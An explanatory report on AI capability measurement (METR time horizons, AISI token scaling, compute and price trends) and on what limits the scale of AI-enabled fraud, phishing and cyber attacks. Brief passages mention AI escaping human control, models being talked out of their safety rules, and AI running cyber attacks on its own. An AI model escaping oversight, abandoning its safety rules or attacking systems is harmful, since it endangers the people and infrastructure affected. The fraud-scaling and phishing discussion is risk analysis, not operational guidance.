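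The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, many of which a model either always completes or always fails. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. An agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

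If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, unlimited attempts would still complete only about two-thirds of these tasks. By contrast, ten attempts per task would complete 99.9% of them if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. The formula for cost per success is therefore too optimistic for these tasks.

High reliability is harder to measure than a 50% success rate. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but he estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of them impossible, no agent could reach 99%, and every agent's estimated horizon would be zero.

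Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without that assumption. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a person giving up after three hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the chart is a better guide to the speed of progress than to what any particular model can do. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

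### Tasks longer than 16 hours

When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best agents could do almost all the tasks in the revised set.

When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, its estimated horizon is imprecise because the position of the curve depends on a handful of failures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

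METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and have become more difficult to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and ones that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

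Adding longer tasks extends the range of difficulty that can be measured, but makes the human times less reliable. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is very expensive, so estimates are likely to replace more and more of the measured times.

### Why longer tasks might be harder

Tasks that take humans longer may be harder for AI agents because they have more steps, each of which has to go right. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task almost never. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives this as a possible reason why human time predicts failure so well on some benchmarks.

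The argument fails if a task takes people a long time for some reason other than its number of steps, or if the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that catches and fixes 95% of its errors has a fatal error rate of 0.05% per step and completes the 1,000-step task 61% of the time. Human time may also mean different things in different kinds of work.

### Computer use, video and freelance work

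The July 2025 study applied the time horizon to nine existing benchmarks outside METR's own set. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. In his later note, Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

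With gaps this large, a task that takes a person less time can be harder for an AI. For example, an agent might have a 100-minute horizon for programming and a two-minute horizon for computer use. With a slope of 0.6 in both, it would have a 61% chance of completing a one-hour programming task but only a 20% chance of completing a ten-minute computer-use task.

The computer-use figure is rough. METR had only overall scores for that benchmark, so it had to assume a slope of 0.6, and a wrong slope can cause large errors when the horizon is far from the typical task length. The benchmark's creators also observed that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures. If that is right, much of the gap reflected one missing skill, and an agent that learned to click accurately could have gained years of apparent progress at once. Computer use has improved greatly since then, as GPT-6 Astra's score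 on OSWorld 2.0 shows, so the gap may now be much smaller.

The same study also tested whether video length predicts how hard questions about a video are, and found at most a weak relation. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR then tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions where it knew the length of the relevant part of the video, and found no clear relation between that length and the model's success rate.

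On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Kwa expected price to be a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and wrote that he still doesn't know why it wasn't.

These two results are weaker evidence against human time than they appear, because neither benchmark timed people. Someone with a video player can skip to the right part of an hour-long clip and answer in a minute. METR acknowledges that measured human times might have predicted success better. The results do show that evaluators can't assume a convenient substitute, such as price or length, measures difficulty.

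### Workplace tasks

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found only a weak relation between how long a task takes people and how well language models do it. The researchers turned more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations into about 12,000 specific assignments and had 41 models write answers. People with experience of the job estimated how long each assignment would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time.

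Success barely fell as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time reduced the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%. The same calculation on METR's data gave a reduction of 1.08, enough to take 60% down to 34%. Converted to METR's scale, these slopes are about 0.08 and 0.33 per doubling. (The second is lower than METR's own 0.6, presumably because the calculation pools models of very different ability.)

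The relation between human time and model success also varied by occupation. In half of the 22 job families, it was not statistically clear. Models succeeded at 50% of legal assignments, which took people about 10 hours on average, and at 56% of computing and mathematical assignments, which took about 20 hours.

A time horizon means very little when the slope is this flat, because a small change in the required success rate moves the horizon from minutes to weeks of work. The pooled curve gives a horizon of about four minutes at 70% success, three hours at 60% and 100 hours at 50%.

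Doubling times become misleading in the same way. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, a moderate gain. Because the curve is so flat, that small upward shift moved its crossing points far to the right, and the horizon doubled every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would have doubled the horizon roughly every 20 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

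They considered several explanations for the difference from METR's result. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones left its slope at 0.99. People may have misjudged how long assignments take, and random errors like these flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think a difference in the work itself is more likely. Finding a bug has one right outcome and many steps that can go wrong, whereas a staff memo can be acceptable in many forms.

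The survey's design may also explain some of it. The prompt gave the models all the information they needed, and they wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. A week of an engineer's work probably wouldn't fit in that space, so for the longest tasks the raters may have been judging a summary or a plan. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most and so made the curve steeper. That is true if raters judged short answers by the standard of the full job, but not if they judged them by what one could reasonably write in 700 words. The study is good evidence about producing text at work, but weaker evidence about agents carrying out long projects.

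### A flat stretch in METR's own data

Human time predicts difficulty for AI better on some parts of METR's scale than on others. The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a curve that can bend, and estimated how difficult each task is for AI from all the agents' results together. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all.

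So a model makes much less progress when its horizon grows from three minutes to 30 than when it grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted the results on the others. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

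The correction mostly affects older models. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Human time remains a strong predictor of difficulty over METR's full range. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model directly from the fitted curves, without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to measure programming ability well, even where its minutes and hours can't be taken literally.

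This result is more worrying for the longer tasks that METR has begun to add. Nobody knew about the flat stretch until someone looked for it, and there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people weeks.

### Software that agents can check for themselves

The largest known departure from METR's horizons is in programming, the field they are meant to describe. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated public models' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. He put it at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, if the models could spend about as much as a person would cost. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, compared with the factor of four he had previously expected, and he thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible.

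His explanation is that the agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until they pass. A bad decision does little harm because a failed test soon reveals it. The agent can therefore make many errors and still succeed if it has the time and money to continue. Doubling the horizon may even become easier as agents improve, since an agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes has no obvious point at which it must stop.

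Easy checking also helps during training, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. But Greenblatt thinks being able to check during the task matters more. He sees a bigger gap between tasks the agent can check itself and tasks only the developer can check than between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

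He tried this on two projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders along the way, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One program came close to a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low. He also gave the agents an AI research task, which was to improve something already well optimised, and they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They could measure their results there too, but they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

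Greenblatt's estimate is a personal judgment, based on his own trials and on results he had seen from others, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. His range is very wide, from a month to several years, and he expects the 90% horizon to be far shorter, more like hours or days. Even if his figure were several times too high or too low, a large gap would remain between two groups of software tasks that take people equally long. He thinks horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's set, so horizons can be shorter than METR's as well as longer.

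### Tokens needed and human time

The best recent evidence for using human time to measure task difficulty comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long tasks take humans with how many tokens agents need to solve them, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any of the agents, so that wasteful runs would not distort the result.

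The tokens needed rose with human time according to a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

If the exponent a is 1, a task that takes a person 100 times as long needs 100 times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs only about 25 times as many (100^0.7 ≈ 25). At a fixed price per token, the person's cost would then grow 100-fold and the AI's about 25-fold, so the AI's cost advantage would be about four times as large on the long task as on the short one, provided it succeeds at both.

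That proviso is important because the data include only tasks that at least one agent solved, since an unsolved task has no cheapest successful run to compare. The power law is therefore not evidence that agents can do long tasks. The long tasks in the data may also be the ones that happen to suit AI, in which case the true exponent would be higher.

AISI also gives a rough illustration in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. These figures grow much faster than the power law implies. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with an exponent of 1 it should need 40 times as many tokens, not 1,000 times. Perhaps the illustration refers to typical runs and the exponent to those that use the fewest tokens, but the discrepancy is a reason not to use either for precise forecasts.

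Even if the law holds, it describes the amount of work in a task, not the chance of getting it right. An agent might need a billion tokens for a long task and still complete it nearly every time. Human time therefore seems to be a better guide to how many tokens an AI will need to succeed than to whether it will succeed. AISI has found the pattern only in programming and cybersecurity, with a lot of variation around the trend, and expects that it could change as models become more efficient.

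### Larger token budgets

If tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens, a token cap will stop agents on those tasks first. An evaluator may then conclude that the tasks were too difficult, when the agents had run out of tokens. The cap can therefore account for part of the relation between human time and failure.

AISI measured how the token cap affects the 80% time horizon by scoring the same models on its cybersecurity tasks at different caps. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the best current models from about two hours to about 14. The horizon of one recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. About 8% of the tasks were solved only at caps of 10 million tokens or more.

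Raising the token cap 20-fold made the horizon about seven times as long. If tokens were the only constraint, under the power law the horizon would be at least 20 times as long, and about 70 times as long with an exponent of 0.7. So the agents must also fail at long tasks for other reasons, or need far more tokens to succeed 80% of the time than the successful run that used the fewest.

The larger cap also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low cap hides more of their ability. METR checks whether its agents had enough tokens, which should reduce the problem in its figures. But two organisations that use different caps can report different rates of progress for the same models without either making a mistake.

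Extra tokens don't help on every task. Going from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation, which resembles Greenblatt's, is that extra tokens help most when an agent can run its code or test its attack and learn from the result, and little when it gets no feedback.

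AISI also compared successive models on individual tasks and found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, despite better overall results. Some of these reversals will be due to chance if each task was run only a few times, and AISI has not yet published the full analysis. But if human time captured everything that makes a task difficult, a model with a longer horizon and a similar slope would be more likely to succeed at every task, and real reversals on this scale would not happen.

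## What lets a harmful capability reach scale

A low cost per success makes a harmful act affordable, but it doesn't determine how often the act will happen. Scale means the number of successful harmful acts that offenders can carry out in a given period. It depends on how much money they have, how much computing power they can get, how many targets they can reach, and how fast people can do the steps that AI can't. Whichever of these runs out first sets the limit:

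scale = min( B/s, Q/q, T, H/h )

Here B is the offenders' budget and s is the cost per success. Q is the computing power available to them and q is the amount each success uses. T is the number of targets they can reach where the act would work. H is the number of hours the people involved can work and h is the number each success takes.

In a hypothetical fraud operation, three people work full time and have $10,000 a month to spend. AI finds and writes to the victims, but a person has to spend two hours moving the money from each successful fraud.

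| Limit | Calculation | Successful frauds per month |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10,000 / $5 per success | 2,000 |
| Computing power | 1 billion tokens / 200,000 tokens per success | 5,000 |
| Targets | 60,000 people they can contact, 5% of whom would fall for it | 3,000 |
| People's time | 480 hours / 2 hours per success | 240 |

The gang has time for only 240 frauds a month, so a free model would not add any. If a new tool cut the human step to six minutes, the gang would have time for 4,800 frauds but money for only 2,000. If the cost per success then fell to 50 cents, the gang could afford 20,000 but would run out of victims at 3,000.

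The limits affect one another. Money can buy people's time, so the cost per success already includes the wages of anyone the gang can easily hire. Time is a separate limit only when suitable people are scarce, which is common in crime because a gang can't advertise and any recruit might inform on it. Lower costs also enlarge the pool of targets. Someone with $300 in the bank becomes worth defrauding when the cost per success falls from $500 to $5.

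Defenders can shrink the pool, though their work sometimes helps attackers first. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). A disclosure protects everyone who installs the fix, but it can also show attackers how to attack those who haven't installed it.

Scale measures the number of harmful acts, but deployment risk also depends on how severe each one is. One attack on a power grid may do more damage than the theft of 10,000 passwords.

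### The limiting step

Moving the money is the limiting step in the invented fraud, and the same reasoning applies to any project in which people still do part of the work. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours and AI takes over 95 of them at negligible cost. Each project now needs only five hours from people, so the same people can do 20 times as many. If AI takes over 50 hours, they can do twice as many. In general, if AI takes over a share a of the hours, the number of projects rises by this factor:

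multiplier = 1 / (1 − a)

| Hours AI takes over, out of 100 | Hours left for people | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 20 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

Most of the gain from automating a 100-hour project comes at the end. Raising AI's share from 95 hours to 99 multiplies output by five, as much as automating the first 80 hours did. Models that can do 90% and 99% of the work might look similar on a benchmark, but people can complete ten times as many projects with the second. If AI does all 100 hours, people's time no longer limits output.

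Under Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, the part of a computer program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, replacing the sequential part with the novel part of a task, which AI leaves to people. It also discusses a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, in which extra capacity goes into larger problems instead of faster work. Suppose the human part of a harmful project always takes five hours, because a person only chooses the goal and collects the proceeds. Offenders could then expand the AI's part from 95 hours to 950 without working longer themselves, which would make their projects larger but not more numerous.

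The multiplier falls quickly if people have to check the AI's work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the AI's 95 hours add 9.5 hours of checking to the five hours of human work, and the multiplier drops from 20 to 6.9. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes this checking bottleneck to AI's uneven ability, and cites the experiment in which consultants couldn't tell which tasks AI did well. Some offenders can skip the checks, because a fraudster loses almost nothing when a stranger ignores a clumsy message, while a company that sends its customers nonsense will lose them. That sort of crime may therefore scale better than honest work done with the same model.

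The order of the steps matters too, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation. If the AI's 95 hours form a single block, a person hands the work over once and the multiplier stays close to 20. If human steps split those hours into 20 blocks and each handover takes 15 minutes, the handovers add five hours and the multiplier falls to 10.

Some steps may limit output however much computing power there is. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) borrows a definition of a bottleneck from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when someone does more and more of the task, or when each extra unit of it becomes more and more valuable. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. People may keep doing such a task because automating it costs too much, or because no amount of computing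 could automate it. The second reason would apply even if computing power were unlimited. A crime has a physical step if someone must handle materials or meet a victim, but not if it consists entirely of text and clicks.

### More crimes per offender, or more offenders

The multiplier describes what existing offenders can do with their time. AI can also increase the number of people able to offend. That increase depends more on which hours of work AI takes over than on how many.

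Suppose a crime takes 100 hours of work, of which five need a rare expert and the other 95 need only patience. If AI takes over the 95 ordinary hours, experts who already commit the crime can do so 20 times as often, but nobody else becomes able to commit it. If AI takes over the five expert hours instead, existing offenders can commit the crime only about 5% more often, but anyone willing to put in 95 hours can now commit it too. If 100 experts and 10,000 other people were willing, the number of potential offenders would rise about a hundredfold. Counting only the hours saved would make automating the ordinary work seem 19 times as important as automating the expert work.

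The two kinds of growth call for different responses. The police can stop a very productive gang by arresting a few people, but that won't work against thousands of unconnected beginners. When a crime already has plenty of offenders and few suitable targets, newcomers mostly compete for the same victims and add little harm. When one successful attack would be a catastrophe, the number of people able to attempt it matters most, because very few of the experts who could carry it out today would want to.

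Open models make it easier for people to start committing crimes, since anyone can download one and its developer can't cut off their access. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. That comparison uses general benchmarks, so the lag for a particular harmful skill could be longer or shorter.

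### How much work the hardware can do

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much as one person but only on tasks that AI can do at all. The 90% confidence interval was 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

The calculation begins with the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, which Epoch estimated in two ways:

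- **From hardware.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 processors for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter more for developers who use the model through their own software, that comes to about 20 trillion tokens.

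Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, which is the source of most of the uncertainty. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million figure comes from combining these methods. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

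Even the low estimates would allow a lot of crime. If offenders could use one-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity, they would have 7,000 digital workers, with a range of 400 to 300,000. These workers would also be cheap. By Epoch's figures, debugging that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, excluding the cost of failures and checks.

The hardware has grown a great deal since then. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component in short supply, to work out how many processors factories could make, then multiplies that by the number of agents each processor can run. With today's most capable models, the estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Running day and night, they would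 work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the central estimate is 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

These numbers are not an update of the 7 million, because they cover the whole industry instead of one company and measure hours spent running instead of work done. An agent that fails all day therefore counts as much as one that succeeds. Slow data centre construction could also delay some of the hardware.

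Estimates of how fast AI capacity is growing differ because they measure different things. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth in the total available computing power at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has grown faster than either. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

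The likely reason is memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a model can read a whole prompt in parallel, which mostly requires arithmetic, but writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights and stored data about the text so far, so writing speed depends mainly on how fast memory can deliver data. Newer chips deliver data much faster, but long texts use far more of this capacity. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's latest chips worldwide could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. An agent that works for hours on a large code base is closer to the second case, so computing capacity limits long break-ins much more than short messages.

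In the same article, from May 2026, Epoch expected demand to exceed supply. Demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, though the evidence on demand was indirect. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. By October, Li and Bye thought a glut was also possible, if demand grew too slowly to use all the hardware under construction. A shortage would hamper an offender who needs the best model for days at a time, but it would do little to stop one whose task a small model can do, because small models soon match what the best ones could do before.

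### Falling prices, and one that stopped falling

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

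The price of a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This could leave defenders little time. A task that costs $1,000 when AI first manages it would cost about $13 a year later at the initial rate, so almost anyone could soon afford an attack that only a funded group could repeat at first. (In the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that an open-weight model built working browser exploits for about $1,000 each.) But it's not clear that the rate for exam questions applies to long tasks done by agents.

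*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, prices fell about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

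Much of the gap between 13-fold and twofold probably arises because the studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye's calculation assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers model prices across the market. An offender whose task needs only last year's level of ability can switch in the same way, but one who always needs the newest model may see no fall in price at all. Neither figure is precise. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift for an index falling at 0.73 log points a year.

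Prices also fall at different speeds for different tasks. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost per success fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on a harder set. Among tasks that AI can already do, some will therefore become cheap years before others.

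### Do weak spots make AI safer?

As money and computing power become less of a constraint, whether a harmful capability reaches scale depends more on the steps that AI still does badly. Researchers disagree about how much protection those steps give.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind give reasons for both reassurance and concern about uneven models. On the reassuring side, they say catastrophic acts such as a biological attack rarely depend on one narrow skill, because they combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. A very uneven model may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields unless people fill its gaps. Those people would probably also supervise it more closely, so it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an even model.

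Morris and colleagues also describe an opposing effect, the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend that has great strength and no common sense. A model with superhuman coding or scientific ability but little awareness of context could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. A weakness can also add to the danger, as when a model is good at cyber attacks and bad at resisting users who try to talk it out of its safety rules. Morris and colleagues offer no data on which effect is larger and call for research on it.

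A simple model in Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, helps to show when each side is right. A project succeeds only if every step does, which economists call an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Whoever is better at a step can do it, provided that people and AI can divide the work cheaply. Here is an invented project with ten steps:

| Who does the work | Success rate on each of nine steps | Success rate on the tenth | Whole project succeeds |
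|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 99% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Person alone | 60% | 90% | 0.9% |
| AI does nine steps, person does the tenth | 99% | 90% | 82% |

If an AI is weak at one step of a harmful project, that weakness nearly always stops it when it works alone. The weakness gives almost no protection when a person who wants the project to succeed can do that step. The argument that uneven abilities limit harm is therefore strongest for a model acting on its own, and for offenders who lack the missing skill and can't find anyone who has it.

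Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* focuses on misuse and reaches the more worrying conclusion. An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, not one that can do everything. If AI stays uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. It accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on general ability, and Morris and colleagues largely agree.

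An AI may also work around a skill it lacks. The first chess programs to beat world champions had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition and won by searching enormous numbers of moves. Go programs could already beat the best professionals in ordinary games when, in 2023, an amateur beat a strong one by exploiting a blind spot that a human player would have noticed. People who judge a task by how humans do it may therefore overestimate the skills it requires.

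Reports of real attacks suggest that people fill the gaps in AI's abilities. Of the 289 cyber attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), AI assisted a human in 197, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The list covers only attacks that someone noticed and published. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase in victims among the general population between polls in June and September 2026. Something was evidently still limiting the scale of attacks, at least those that ordinary people notice.

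Coey points out that some jobs are too messy to divide, so a person or an AI has to do all the steps, including the ones they do badly. But he also expects employers to reorganise jobs so that AI can do more of them. Offenders have the same incentive and more freedom, because they can abandon a crime that doesn't suit AI and choose one that does. A weakness in AI that blocks one kind of fraud may therefore make another kind more common.

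The cost of failure matters as well. Coey says that a model's best performance counts most when a single success is enough, and its worst when a single failure could be disastrous. An AI that succeeds at an attack once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. But suppose every failure carries a 5% risk that the police catch the attacker. The chance of succeeding before being caught is then:

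0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

AI's unreliability protects people well against crimes in which a failed attempt exposes the offender, but poorly against those in which the offender can fail anonymously and lose little.

### Will the weak spots close?

If weak spots limit some harms today, future risk depends on how long they last. Morris and colleagues think unevenness will probably persist, but they concede that it could be temporary. A sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its weaknesses. Toner describes a common version of this view, in which AI becomes able to automate AI research and then fixes everything it is bad at. She doesn't rule this out, but she expects AI to stay uneven. AI could stay uneven and still eventually surpass people at nearly everything, and she thinks the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a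 great deal along the way.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* is more pessimistic about closing the gap because it treats the novel part of a task as a structural limit that larger models alone can't remove. Coey doubts that any kind of work is reserved for humans in this way. Evolution gave people an advantage over machines in recognising faces, using language and reading others' intentions, but AI has steadily caught up in all of them, and he sees no reason for scientific taste and judgment to be different. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 support his view for weaknesses that can be measured, but Mollick still finds failures of taste, which support the view in *The Novelty Bottleneck*.

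Both sides should be wary of using an AI's weakest abilities as a warning sign. Coey notes that by the time a very uneven model matches people at its worst task, it will be far better than them at most others, so an evaluator who waits for that moment will be late. Morris and colleagues think that a higher minimum level of general ability makes new dangerous strengths more likely, but they would track those strengths separately because they can appear without warning. A sudden improvement at finding software flaws, for example, could endanger banks or power grids before anyone had strengthened their defences. Toner concludes that if AI stays uneven, defensive uses such as cyberdefence and biodefence need deliberate support now, because they may not improve as fast as offensive ones.

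If AI's weak spots do disappear, the protection they provide may end abruptly, because automating the last few hours of human work on a project multiplies output far more than automating the first few. After that, only money, computing power and the supply of targets will limit the number of harmful projects.

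## Fraud and persuasion: short tasks repeated many times

Fraud by message and political persuasion consist almost entirely of words, so AI's weak spots hinder it less than in most crimes. Both break down into short tasks. A person can research a stranger and write a tailored scam email in about seven minutes, and a conversation that shifts a political opinion takes ten or fifteen. Tasks this short count as easy on a human-time anchor, and models could already do them in 2024. Larger experiments have since compared models with skilled people and priced the results.

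### Targeted phishing

Phishing means tricking people into opening a harmful link or giving up information, usually by email. Generic phishing uses the same message for everyone, while spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. Tailoring messages for thousands of people used to take too long.

In the best-known early trial, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people who had signed up through university flyers and mailing lists (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Of those who got ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved. The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence because each group had only about 25 people, and the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the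 AI wrote a separate one for each recipient.

In a later and much larger trial, Czybik and colleagues (2026) emailed all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Type of email | Sent | Clicks, as a share of delivered emails | Time to research and write each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% | n/a |
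| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | n/a |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.4% | 45 seconds |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes |

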